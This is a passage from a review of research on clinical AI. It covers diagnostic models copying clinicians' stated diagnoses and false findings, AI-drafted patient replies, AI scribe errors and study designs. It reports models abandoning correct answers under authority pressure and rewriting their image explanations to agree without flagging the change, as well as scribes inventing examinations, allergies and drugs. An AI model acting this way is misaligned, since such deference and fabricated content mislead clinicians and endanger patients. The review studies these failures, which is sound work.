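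The real notes show how much help such clinicians can lose. In the runs based on the 25 misleading notes, GPT-4o listed the correct diagnosis 482 times out of 500 when it saw only the case, and 306 times when it also saw the notes. Nearly all of the loss came from one of the five cases, where its success fell from 90.0% to 2.2%. Nine clinicians had missed that diagnosis, and GPT-4o would usually have suggested it if they had not first told it what they thought. In three of the other cases, it listed the correct diagnosis every time, with or without the notes, so the average is a poor guide to the risk in a particular case.

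Models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians rated how badly each misleading next step could harm the patient. Of the steps they rated as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%. These figures count a step if it appeared in any of 20 runs, so a doctor who asked once would see fewer of them. Misleading notes hardly increased Gemini 3 Pro's overlap with the harmful steps, which suggests that it would have proposed most of the ones it repeated even without the notes.

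Running the same prompt many times offers some protection. When the researchers kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter would also have removed 20.5% of the experts' helpful steps.

Lopez and colleagues distinguish this copying from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user whether or not the user is right. Copying is harder for a doctor to notice because the copied diagnosis appears in a list headed as the model's own analysis, without a phrase such as "You are right" to signal agreement.

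### A false finding from a radiologist

The copying in those cases involved opinions and plans. Roy and colleagues tested whether a false statement could also change what a model reports seeing in an image. Their August 2026 experiment with AI agents, mentioned earlier for its Claude Opus 5 result, covered four Claude models and 20 questions. The table shows how each model responded to a false finding from a tool or a radiologist. It includes only the questions that the model had first answered correctly from the image alone, between 13 and 18 for each model.

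| Model | Gave up the right answer after the tool's finding | Gave it up after the radiologist's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.9% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.0% | 86.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.7% | 76.9% |

The more advanced models deferred to the tool less often, but all four usually deferred to the radiologist. The advanced models deferred less to the tool partly because they did not always use its findings. Claude Sonnet 5 did not call the tool in seven of its 15 cases, so it never received the false finding in those cases. Claude Opus 5 gave the same answer in 16 of 18 cases whether the tool's finding was true or false, which suggests that it mostly ignored the tool rather than detecting its errors.

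Gaube and colleagues found that physicians followed wrong advice about as often whether its supposed source was an AI or a radiologist. The Claude models behaved differently, but the radiologist's name may not be the reason, because the format of the finding changed along with its source. Researchers could separate these explanations by putting a machine's finding in an ordinary sentence and, in another test, delivering a radiologist's finding through the tool. Roy and colleagues had planned to continue the audit to 251 cases but stopped at 20, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

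Other evidence suggests that authority does matter. The review *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which users pressed models to accept wrong answers about medical images. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reversed a correct answer in 45.98% of trials and GPT-4.1 in 59.15%. Pressure was most effective when the user posed as a senior physician. These models are older, but the four in Roy's audit, some of them recent, gave way even more often to the sentence attributed to a radiologist.

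The models' explanations are perhaps the most worrying part of the audit, because they changed to fit the new answer. In one case, Claude Opus 5 first described both halves of the diaphragm as normally domed, with no flattening to suggest over-inflated lungs. Once given the false finding, it reported over-inflated lungs and a loss of the normal dome, "in agreement with the reviewing radiologist". Its explanations almost never mentioned a conflict with the first answer. A doctor who read only the second reply would see an apparently independent description of the image, although the model had described it correctly just before.

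In the three weaker models, an instruction to check automated findings against the image seemed to reduce errors when the tool reported false findings, but the sample was too small to establish this. The instruction did not make the explanations more candid.

### How much agreement is worth

A model's agreement with a doctor is evidence for the diagnosis only if the model is more likely to agree when the doctor is right than when the doctor is wrong. Suppose doctors diagnose 200 patients and are right about 100 of them. They consult two models. The first receives only the facts of each case, while the second also receives the doctor's diagnosis. The numbers in the table are invented.

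| | Model has not seen the diagnosis | Model has seen the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the doctor is right | 80 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Agrees when the doctor is wrong | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Doctor is right, given that the model agrees | 80 of 90 (89%) | 95 of 155 (61%) |
| Doctor is right, given that the model disagrees | 20 of 110 (18%) | 5 of 45 (11%) |

Before consulting either model, a doctor has a 50% chance of being right. Agreement from the first model raises this to 89%, but agreement from the second raises it only to 61%. A doctor who gives the second model's agreement as much weight as the first's will be far too confident.

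The difference comes from the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that the model agrees when the doctor is right divided by the chance that it agrees when the doctor is wrong. The ratio is 8 for the first model (80% ÷ 10%) and about 1.6 for the second (95% ÷ 60%). Multiplying the initial odds that the doctor is right by this ratio gives the odds after the model agrees. If a model agreed with everyone, the ratio would be 1 and its agreement would not be evidence that the doctor is right, however well the model diagnosed patients on its own.

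Disagreement, by contrast, is a stronger warning when it comes from a model that usually agrees with the doctor, as the last row of the table shows.

Such ratios can be estimated from figures in Lopez and colleagues' study. In a further test, each model chose a final diagnosis, and a simulated clinician then argued for a different one. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had been wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if it had been right.

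| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 1.03 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning | 26.3 to 27.5% | 5.6 to 7.3% | About 4 |

When a doctor persuaded GPT-4o to change its answer, the change was almost no evidence of which of them was right. A change by GPT-5 with extended reasoning was stronger evidence, but that model also rejected the doctor's correct argument almost three-quarters of the time. These results apply only when the doctor and the model disagree at first and one of them is right.

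The effect of the clinician's reasons differed between models. GPT-5 without extended reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis in 16.5% of runs when the clinician only named a wrong one, and in 45.7% when the clinician also gave reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned it more often without reasons (73.9%) than with them (42.9%). A clinician therefore can't assume that suggesting a diagnosis without reasons will influence a model less than arguing for it.

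It is rational for a model to move somewhat towards the doctor's view. *BASIL* (2025), a method for measuring sycophancy, treats a user's opinion as evidence. A doctor who has examined the patient may know things that the prompt leaves out, and a model that ignored the doctor's opinion would waste that information. But the doctor has already used that information to reach the diagnosis. If the model uses the doctor's opinion as evidence and the doctor then uses the model's agreement as evidence, the same observation counts twice. Seeing the diagnosis may make the model's answer more accurate, but it also makes the model's agreement less informative to the doctor.

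Even a model that has not seen the diagnosis is not fully independent of the doctor because, like the Madrid copilot, it relies on what the doctor found. In the lymph-node example, withholding the word "sarcoidosis" would keep the model from copying the diagnosis, but the nodes would still point towards it. Consulting the model first therefore helps with a mistaken hypothesis but does little about a mistaken finding, which somebody has to catch by checking the scan again.

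### The clinician's half of the loop

Omar, Lopez and Roy, each with colleagues, measured what models do with false input, but none of them showed the replies to doctors to see what the doctors believed or wrote. Lopez and colleagues state that they did not measure how the models' behaviour affects human decisions. The claim that clinicians take the replies as independent confirmation is therefore mostly an inference.

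Everett's trial offers some support for it, since nearly all the physicians in the second-opinion group reported feeling more confident after consulting a model that often repeated their diagnoses. But this does not show whether their confidence was justified, or whether they would have been less confident if they had known that the model was copying them.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested the effect on people more directly, though their participants were 557 members of the public solving a number puzzle. They saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers had to be even. Over three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 what they thought the rule was, rated their confidence, and received another sequence. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" might see 8-10-12,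 which fits both the guess and the real rule and so cannot show that the guess is wrong.

Only 5.9% of people who used the ordinary chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who received random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary chatbot also inflated people's confidence about as much as one that the researchers had told to confirm users' guesses.

Batista and Griffiths argue that this can happen to a perfectly rational person. Someone who assumes that the examples come from the world should grow more confident with each one that fits their guess. But the chatbot selected the examples because they fit, so they contain no new information about whether the guess is true. Even true examples can have this effect. A doctor who asks which of a patient's findings support sarcoidosis could receive an accurate list and become more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

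Doctors might be less swayed by a model's agreement than people solving a puzzle for a small payment, because they know other diseases that would explain the same findings and they know what they typed. But they might be more swayed, because a busy doctor with a plausible diagnosis wants a reason to stop looking. An experiment could test this by showing doctors the same agreeing reply and telling a randomly chosen half that the model had seen their diagnosis first. If both halves became equally confident, the doctors would be treating a repetition of their own diagnosis as an independent opinion. The experiment would need cases in which the doctors were wrong. It would also have to record whether they cancelled a test or stopped considering another disease, because their diagnosis would not change.

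## AI-drafted notes and messages that clinicians sign

A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis still has to write something down before the answer reaches anyone else, but many clinics now let software do that writing too. The software drafts replies to patients' messages or turns a recorded visit into a note, and the doctor reads and signs the draft. If the doctor misses a false statement, a patient may act on it, or the next clinician may take it for something a colleague saw or heard.

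### Four flawed replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care physicians from the Baltimore-Washington area each reviewed 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained serious errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. One had a typing error in the name of a medicine, another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and a third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

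At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Seven to nine physicians sent each flawed draft unchanged, and at least four others edited it but left the error in, so an edit is poor evidence that someone has checked the content.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% of the physicians found the drafts trustworthy, 75% found them safe to use and 70% found them accurate, while 80% agreed that they reduced cognitive workload. Of the 20 physicians, 15 called the drafts safe and 19 sent an error, so at least 14 did both. Their good opinion of the drafts had some basis, since 14 of the 18 had no serious error. Biro and colleagues suggest that this reliability may have made the physicians complacent. They may have felt less workload partly because they checked less.

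The physicians did not answer the same messages without drafts, so the number of errors that came from the drafts is unknown. Some physicians might have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug on their own, but hardly any would have made the same typing error. The physicians also knew that no real patient was waiting for the reply.

Real patients may receive fewer flawed drafts than the simulation suggests. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. However, the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing* describes an analysis of more than 146,000 portal conversations, which found that drafts could sometimes add editing work. Doctors who check every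 draft properly may save little time, which gives them a reason to check less.

### What AI scribes write down

An AI scribe is software that drafts a clinical note from the conversation between clinician and patient. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the Canadian province chose its 20 approved AI scribe suppliers. Supply Ontario, the province's procurement agency, tested the bidders by sending them all the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

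| Problem in the notes | Approved vendors, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Contained invented information | 9 |
| Missed key details about mental health in at least one test | 17 |
| Missed such details in both tests | 6 |

All 20 vendors had at least one of these problems. The inventions included blood tests and therapy referrals that nobody had mentioned. Some notes included the phrase "no masses found", although nobody discussed masses in the recordings. A later doctor would probably read that phrase as the result of an examination and might see no need to repeat the examination.

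These figures are counts of vendors, not notes. Nine vendors invented something in one or both of their two notes, so if each recording produced one note, between 9 and 18 of the 40 notes (23 to 45%) contained invented content. Two recordings are far too few to estimate how often a product fails in practice. The vendors also generated the notes offline, and could have run a recording several times and sent the best result. On the other hand, the C.D. Howe Institute (2026) relays a caution that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025 and that such tools are changing quickly.

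Accuracy hardly affected which vendors won approval. It carried 4% of the marks, compared with 30% for a domestic presence in Ontario, and a vendor could score zero on it and still qualify. The minister responsible, Stephen Crawford, replied that medical practitioners will always review the notes before a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Under the guidelines, doctors were supposed to review the notes, but the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has agreed to look into requiring this confirmation in future contracts, though a doctor could still confirm without comparing the note with the visit.

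A larger audit gives a better idea of what scribes get wrong. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Fifty-seven of the consultations were British primary care visits with real clinicians and actors as patients, 45 came from a US collection of clinic visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

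Claude Opus 5 searched the notes 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors. It set aside the less important ones, and the remaining 5,898 went to two models, each told to refute an error if a refutation was at all defensible. A third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings in 177 notes, 31.3% of the total.

Many of these errors concern facts that a diagnosis depends on. Two of the products wrote physical examination findings into notes of telephone consultations. One replaced the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug. One note recorded an electrocardiogram as done when the clinic had not yet arranged it, so the next doctor might look for a result instead of ordering the test. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. None of the products had access to a patient record,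 which would have supplied names and dates. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of flawed notes falls to 24.8%.

The share also depends heavily on how strictly the reviewer defines an error. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and had one of the two models review the same possible errors again, this time keeping anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected. The share of notes with an error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. Two clinicians who judged separate samples without knowing the models' verdicts upheld 32 of 33 accepted findings. They also judged all 13 rejected findings to be real errors, so they may have applied a looser standard than the models or simply agreed with whatever they were shown. The figure of one note in three is therefore close to the strict end of the range.

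### Sentences, notes and visits

Asgari and colleagues reported a hallucination rate of 1.47%, far below 31.3%, but much of the difference comes from what the two teams counted. Asgari's team had 50 doctors check notes written by GPT-4, using a review platform called CREOLA, and found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999. The 12,999 sentences came from 450 notes, an average of about 29 per note. The table converts the result into other units.

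| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 191 ÷ 12,999 | 1.47% hallucinated |
| Note | 191 ÷ 450 | 0.42 hallucinated sentences on average |
| Note with at least one | 1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ | About 35%, if errors fall at random |
| Day with 20 visits | 20 × 0.42 | About 8 hallucinated sentences |

The 35% is an estimate of the share of notes with at least one hallucination. The share would be 42% if no note had more than one, and much lower if the hallucinations were concentrated in a few notes. The estimate is close to the 31.3% in the later audit only by coincidence, because the audit's figure also includes omissions and comes from a different method of review. But the conversion shows that a vendor could truthfully advertise a product as 98.5% free of hallucinations while a doctor using it encountered several a day.

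Omissions are even easier to underestimate. Asgari and colleagues reported an omission rate of 3.45%, a little over twice the hallucination rate, but the two rates have different denominators. The omission rate is a percentage of the 49,590 sentences in the consultation transcripts. The doctors found 1,712 omissions, about nine times the number of hallucinations (191). Hallucinations were more likely to be major (44% compared with 16.7%), but there were still more than three times as many major omissions (286) as major hallucinations (84).

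The 1.47% is also an average over 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, some much worse than others. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript and then wrote the note from that list. This produced 54 hallucinations in 25 notes, more than a quarter of the study's total. One of the best versions produced three in 25 notes. The researchers all worked for Tortus, a company that develops such software. The good versions are a better guide than the average to what a carefully designed product could achieve.

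Counting visits instead of notes changes the error rate again. One of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues tested wrote two notes for each consultation, and 60 of its 282 notes (21.3%) contained a verified error. The share of visits with a flawed note could be anywhere from 21%, if errors always affected both notes, to 43%, if they never did. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* reports that published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%. Studies that count different units or apply different standards for errors could report different rates for equally accurate models, which could explain much of that range.

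### From the draft to the signed note

Neither audit measured which errors a doctor would have caught. Fox and colleagues say so explicitly. The CREOLA reviewers were deliberately looking for errors and had the transcript beside the note, whereas doctors signing notes at the end of a clinic have only their memory of the visit to check against.

Yet regulators rely on this review. Fox and colleagues explain that in Great Britain, a scribe that summarises a consultation does not count as a medical device because a clinician is meant to review the summary.

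The few available figures on how many errors survive review differ widely. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, so about one error in eight survived. In the simulation by Biro and colleagues, physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts. If each of the 31.3% of drafts with a verified error had only one, the first survival rate would leave about 4% of signed notes flawed and the second about 21%.

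The figure for AI scribes could fall anywhere in that range, but there is some reason to fear it is in the upper half. Speech-recognition software tends to get individual words wrong, which often turns the sentence into nonsense, whereas an AI scribe's errors usually read well. Fox and colleagues expect fluent errors to be the easiest to miss, though they call this an inference. However, a doctor signing a scribe's note was in the room with the patient and may remember that nobody examined the rash. Biro's physicians didn't have this advantage, because they were answering messages from fictional patients.

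Memory helps less with omissions, because the doctor has to notice that something is absent. Omissions are also hard to detect with software. In a companion study that Fox and colleagues describe, models that checked notes against transcripts reliably separated clean notes from those with added or altered content, but did little better than chance when a fact was missing. The method that caught the most omissions still found only 36.9% of the affected notes.

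With so little time, a doctor might do best to check the parts of a note where errors do the most harm. Fox and colleagues suggest the allergies and medicines, any examination the visit could not have included, and plans that the note records as completed. They also suggest checking that the note contains the diagnosis the doctor gave the patient, which one product often left out, and the patient's identity if the record does not supply it.

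AI scribes' notes also need to be compared with the notes doctors write themselves. When Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from consultation transcripts, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than GPT-4 and omitted less. But a vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues found hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes. Clinicians could therefore sign many false statements from a scribe without their records becoming less accurate than before. The errors might still differ in kind. A tired doctor may leave out an examination or confuse two patients, but will seldom invent an examination for a telephone call.

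### An invented allergy

The following illustrative case starts from a real error but is otherwise invented. In one of the chest-pain consultations that Fox and colleagues used, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, but a scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin.

Suppose the patient is a 45-year-old woman with asthma whose pain comes from a strained muscle. She has taken aspirin many times without trouble and said so, but a cough covered her answer, and the AI-drafted note lists an aspirin allergy. Her doctor checks the diagnosis and the plan, which are right, and signs the note. The doctor overlooks the allergy because a drug warning looks like a sign of care.

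The practice's software adds aspirin to her allergy list and automatically includes the list in every later note. Six months later, the doctor refers her to an ear, nose and throat clinic for a blocked nose. The referral letter mentions asthma and an aspirin allergy. At the hospital, a language model summarises the letter and three earlier notes, and writes that the record documents the allergy repeatedly. The summary is accurate, but the allergy in all four documents comes from the same inaudible answer.

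The specialist finds polyps in her nose. Asthma, nasal polyps and reactions to aspirin together suggest aspirin-exacerbated respiratory disease, a condition in which aspirin and similar painkillers can bring on breathing trouble. The asthma is real and the specialist saw the polyps, but the aspirin reaction came from the scribe. The specialist therefore makes a wrong diagnosis despite reasoning correctly from the record.

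That diagnosis now makes the original error harder to catch, because a doctor who later doubts the allergy will find a specialist's explanation for it in the record. To correct the record, someone would have to delete both the diagnosis and the entry for aspirin on the allergy list. Years later, she has a heart attack, and the ambulance crew withholds the aspirin they would normally give.

Any of these clinicians could have stopped the error by asking her what happened when she took aspirin. The specialist had the best reason to ask, because the diagnosis depended on the answer. But a reader who sees the same allergy in four documents may think somebody has already asked.

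Evidence exists for several of the individual steps. Fox and colleagues cite a study of hospital records in which 54 to 78% of the text in successive notes was duplicated from earlier ones. The old creatinine result in Tandon's interviews and the miscopied cancer result at Providence, both described earlier, show that models reuse errors already in a record. None of this evidence measures how often an error gets through the whole sequence.

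### After the signature

Sorin and Klang (2026) argue in *AI Scribe Safety* that researchers should measure safety after the clinician has signed the note. Another clinician may read the note, a referral may summarise it, and orders, billing codes, disease registries and other AI tools may draw on it. They want studies to follow an error from the visit through the draft and the signed note into everything that reuses it. Researchers would check whether the information was correct at each point, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care. Omissions can also carry over from the note into later care. If a scribe leaves out a patient's breathlessness, the next doctor may not know that the patient mentioned it.

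Their article is a short letter without new data, and it does not discuss the practical advantages of auditing drafts. Audits are quick, and they give a hospital some measure of accuracy before it buys a product. But they can rank two products wrongly. If one product makes ten obvious errors and another makes five plausible ones, the second scores better in the audit. Yet doctors may catch nine of the obvious errors and only one of the plausible ones, which would leave one error in the notes signed with the first product and four in those signed with the second.

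In the cases that have become public, errors remained after the draft stage. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reports that a London patient was invited to a diabetic screening although he did not have diabetes. A summary by an AI tool called Annie had put diabetes and suspected heart disease in his record, along with a fake hospital address. Patient Safety Learning's retelling adds that a nurse questioned the diagnosis at a routine blood test and looked through the record with him. The entry dated from around the time he had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis.

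Patients have found other errors themselves. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a woman who read in a medical letter that she had supposedly taken the drug. In England, where the health service uses 27 different scribes, the patient watchdog Healthwatch has collected reports of wrong drugs and diagnoses, often noticed by patients, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*. Patients are well placed to spot an illness they do not have or a drug they have never taken, but few could tell that a note misreports what the doctor heard through a stethoscope. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent errors that patients can recognise.

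None of these studies or cases traces a scribe's false statement to a second clinician's wrong diagnosis. In August 2026, Sorin and Klang still listed this as future work. The London case comes closest, but there the false diagnosis was in the AI summary from the start, and the nurse who read it was suspicious.

The patient in London could find the source of the error because the entry was labelled "generated by Annie AI". A note that a doctor has signed may have no such label. Unless the clinic keeps the recording or the original draft, someone who finds a false allergy years later cannot tell whether the error came from the AI scribe or from the doctor mishearing.

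## What each study design can measure

To trace a false statement from a model to a second clinician's diagnosis, researchers would need to know what the model wrote, what the first clinician would have concluded without the model, what went into the record and how the second clinician interpreted that record. Each experiment and audit so far has measured only some of these things.

### Six designs

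| Design | What it identifies | What it leaves unknown | Main threat to validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial with planted errors | The average effect of wrong advice compared with correct advice | Harm compared with no advice, unless one group works unaided | Planted errors may not resemble a model's own |
| Reader study with natural errors | How often clinicians' answers match a model's real mistakes | How many would have made the same mistake alone | Few errors, often in cases that are also hard for people |
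| Answer recorded before and after advice | How often clinicians give up a right answer or correct a wrong one | How many would have changed their minds without advice | Giving a first answer may change how people treat the advice |
| Experiment that changes only the stated source | The effect of believing that advice came from an AI or a person | Whether the advice does more harm than no advice | Participants may overlook or disbelieve the label |
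| Simulated review of drafts | The share of known errors that remain after editing | Whether clinicians would have made the errors when writing unaided | No real patient depends on the result |
| Audit of real records with edit logs | How often a model's errors appear in final records | What the clinician would have written without the model | Reviewers have to guess why a record changed |

Random assignment is the strength of trials with planted errors and of experiments on the stated source of advice. If chance alone decides who reads the wrong advice, a large enough difference between the groups must come from that advice. But these studies can compare only the groups the researchers created. Qazi's trial had no group without advice, so it could not measure whether wrong advice was worse than none.

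Recording an answer before and after advice is the most direct way to see a clinician abandon a correct diagnosis. The weakness, as in the study by Chanda and colleagues, is that people sometimes change their minds on a second look even without advice. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* has the same problem, because its 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed the same 40 cases twice on one day, before and after receiving a model's help.

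An edit log records every change to a note. Researchers can use it to find which sentences of a draft remain in the signed version, but a false sentence may remain because the doctor believed it or because the doctor never read it. The log also cannot show what the doctor would have written unaided. Silent deployment, in which the software generates and stores advice for every patient but hides it from some clinicians, can help with that. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that researchers then know what the software would have recommended even where nobody saw it. Cusacovich and colleagues used this method in their Madrid simulation.

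### Problems that most designs share

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than a model's own. If a researcher changes one number in a correct paragraph, the rest of the paragraph may contradict it and alert the reader. A model that makes a mistake usually makes the rest of the paragraph consistent with it. But a researcher can choose an error that looks ordinary, whereas a model may produce something as odd as "basilar ganglia". Researchers could avoid much of this problem by collecting a model's own errors in advance and showing the same text to every participant.

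Errors are also more common in experiments than in practice. Half of the recommendations for one group in Qazi's trial were wrong, as were 30% of the suggestions in the main part of Dratsch's mammography study and 22% of Biro's draft replies. In real clinics in Kenya, reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 7.8% of GPT-4o's replies (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*). *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) describes the same group's later trial in those clinics. Reviewers examined 1,000 replies that had warned of a critical problem in the clinician's notes and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

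Frequent errors probably make clinicians more suspicious, so experiments may underestimate how readily they accept rare ones. But experiments can greatly overstate how many errors clinicians adopt. If clinicians accept 40% of wrong advice, they adopt 200 errors per 1,000 cases when half the advice is wrong, and about 31 when 7.8% is wrong. A realistic error rate would make experiments very long. To see six wrong answers at a rate of 7.8%, a clinician would have to work through about 77 cases, which would take 16 hours at the pace Qazi and colleagues allowed.

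In a before-and-after study, clinicians give an initial answer before they see the model's. Doing so may change how they treat the model's advice, so the study's acceptance rate may not apply to a clinic where doctors read the model's answer first.

Participants also know that researchers are watching them, which could make doctors check more carefully than usual, an example of the Hawthorne effect. The absence of a real patient could make them less careful, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear. Agweyu and colleagues expect little Hawthorne effect in their audit because it used records of ordinary visits that had already taken place.

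Graders can also bias the results if they can tell which answers had AI help. Hiding the labels may not be enough, since a model's phrasing and thoroughness can reveal its involvement. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), physicians in Nigeria graded two versions of each care plan, one from before a health worker received a model's feedback and one from after. For almost four weeks, a software fault always showed them the unassisted version first. The researchers excluded the affected visits from the grading results, which left 491 of 660.

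Graders can disagree about what makes a plan good even when they do not know which version had AI help. In the same study, academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the assisted versions, while the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. A model may improve the way a plan reads more than the plan itself, and using another model as the grader could make this problem worse. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of 39,849 visits in Kenya, found that the AI tool reduced clinical errors more when language models did the grading than when physicians did. Researchers can at least test whether the AI's involvement was hidden by asking graders to guess which answers had help and checking whether they do better than chance.

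Most experiments last an hour or two, but doctors may use a model for years. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changed with repeated use. A doctor might check every answer in the first week and hardly any after six months of good advice. Doctors can also learn from a tool. In the study of 39,849 visits, the share of visits in which the tool's first response was its most serious warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with access to it.

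A trial that decides at random, case by case, whether to show the model's advice can be distorted if using the tool changes how doctors work. Suppose doctors check less after each answer they read. A doctor who sees advice in half of 100 cases will develop less of this habit than one who sees it in all 100, so the trial will underestimate the effect of full use. Using the tool may also change how the doctor handles the cases without advice, which are meant to be the comparison.

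Wang and Baiocchi propose to randomise the doctors instead. Some would have the tool throughout and some would never have it. Others would start or stop using it on different dates. Comparing new users with long-term users on the same date would show the effect of habit. Comparing doctors who had just lost the tool with doctors who never had it would show whether using it had changed their own skill. The formal results cover yes-or-no decisions with a single recommendation. This excludes many uses of language models, but Wang and Baiocchi argue that the same concepts apply.

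### How many clinicians a study needs

Suppose a hospital wants to test a warning that might reduce the acceptance rate for wrong advice from 40% to 25%. It randomly assigns clinicians to see the advice with or without the warning. The number of wrong-advice cases it needs depends on how much risk it accepts of a false positive and of a false negative.

The significance level is the chance of finding a difference when the warning has no effect, and researchers usually set it at 5%. Power is the chance of finding the difference if it really is as large as they expect, and a common choice is 80%. In the standard formula, these choices enter as 1.96 and 0.84, the matching points on the bell curve:

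Cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

The middle bracket measures how much yes-or-no results vary by chance at the two acceptance rates. The last term is the square of the difference between those rates, so detecting a small difference requires far more cases than detecting a large one.

The formula is valid only if the decisions are independent, as they would be if 149 different clinicians each judged one case. In practice each clinician judges several, and a trusting clinician may accept most of the wrong advice while a sceptical one rejects it. The intraclass correlation measures how similar each clinician's decisions are to one another. It is 0 if decisions by the same clinician are no more alike than decisions by different clinicians, and 1 if every clinician either accepts all the wrong advice or rejects it all.

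The design effect is the factor by which similarity among a clinician's cases increases the number of cases needed. With six wrong-advice cases per clinician and an intraclass correlation of 0.1, it is 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5. The hospital therefore needs about 224 cases in each group, or 38 clinicians with six cases each. The table shows how these numbers change under different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Wrong-advice cases per group | Clinicians per group |
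|---|---|---|
| Fall from 40% to 25%, six cases each, correlation 0.1 | 224 | 38 |
| Twelve cases each instead of six | 313 | 27 |
| Correlation of 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 373 | 63 |
| Fall from 40% to 32.5% instead of 25% | 961 | 161 |

Doubling the decisions each clinician makes from six to twelve reduces the number of clinicians needed by less than a third, because the extra decisions partly repeat the information from the first six. These numbers count only clinicians who read the advice. If 70% of recruits consult the model, as in Qazi's trial, the hospital would need to recruit 55 per group to get 38 who do.

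The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption, and researchers would do better to estimate it in a pilot study. Agweyu and colleagues also assumed a design effect of 1.5 for their trial, but with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006. Their outcome was treatment failure, which depends on much besides the clinician, whereas accepting wrong advice probably depends more on the clinician. According to the AEA RCT Registry, Qazi and colleagues planned to compare groups of 25 doctors case by case and made no allowance for clustering.

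The calculation ignores a second kind of clustering. If all 38 clinicians read the same six wrong answers, the study measures the appeal of those six precisely, but those answers may not be typical. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* has this limitation. A better design would draw each clinician's six from a collection of 50 or more.

### A study of the whole chain

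No published study has compared clinicians with and without wrong advice and then followed their notes to another clinician. One that did could start with 60 written cases in which a current model had given a wrong diagnosis on its own. Each clinician would diagnose 30 cases over several sessions. Six would come from this collection, and 24 would be cases that the model had got right. For the six, chance would assign each clinician to one of four groups:

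- no advice on any of the 30 cases
- correct advice from an AI
- the model's original wrong advice, labelled as coming from an AI
- the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from an experienced colleague

The three groups with advice would receive correct advice on the other 24 cases, with the same label as on the six. At most 20% of the advice each clinician receives would be wrong. That is a higher share than in the Kenyan clinics, but low enough for the clinician to have good reason to trust the advice. The software would record whether the clinician opened the advice.

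A random half of each group would also write down a diagnosis before seeing any advice. In the group that gets no advice, this half would then look at the case again, to measure how often clinicians change their diagnosis without advice.

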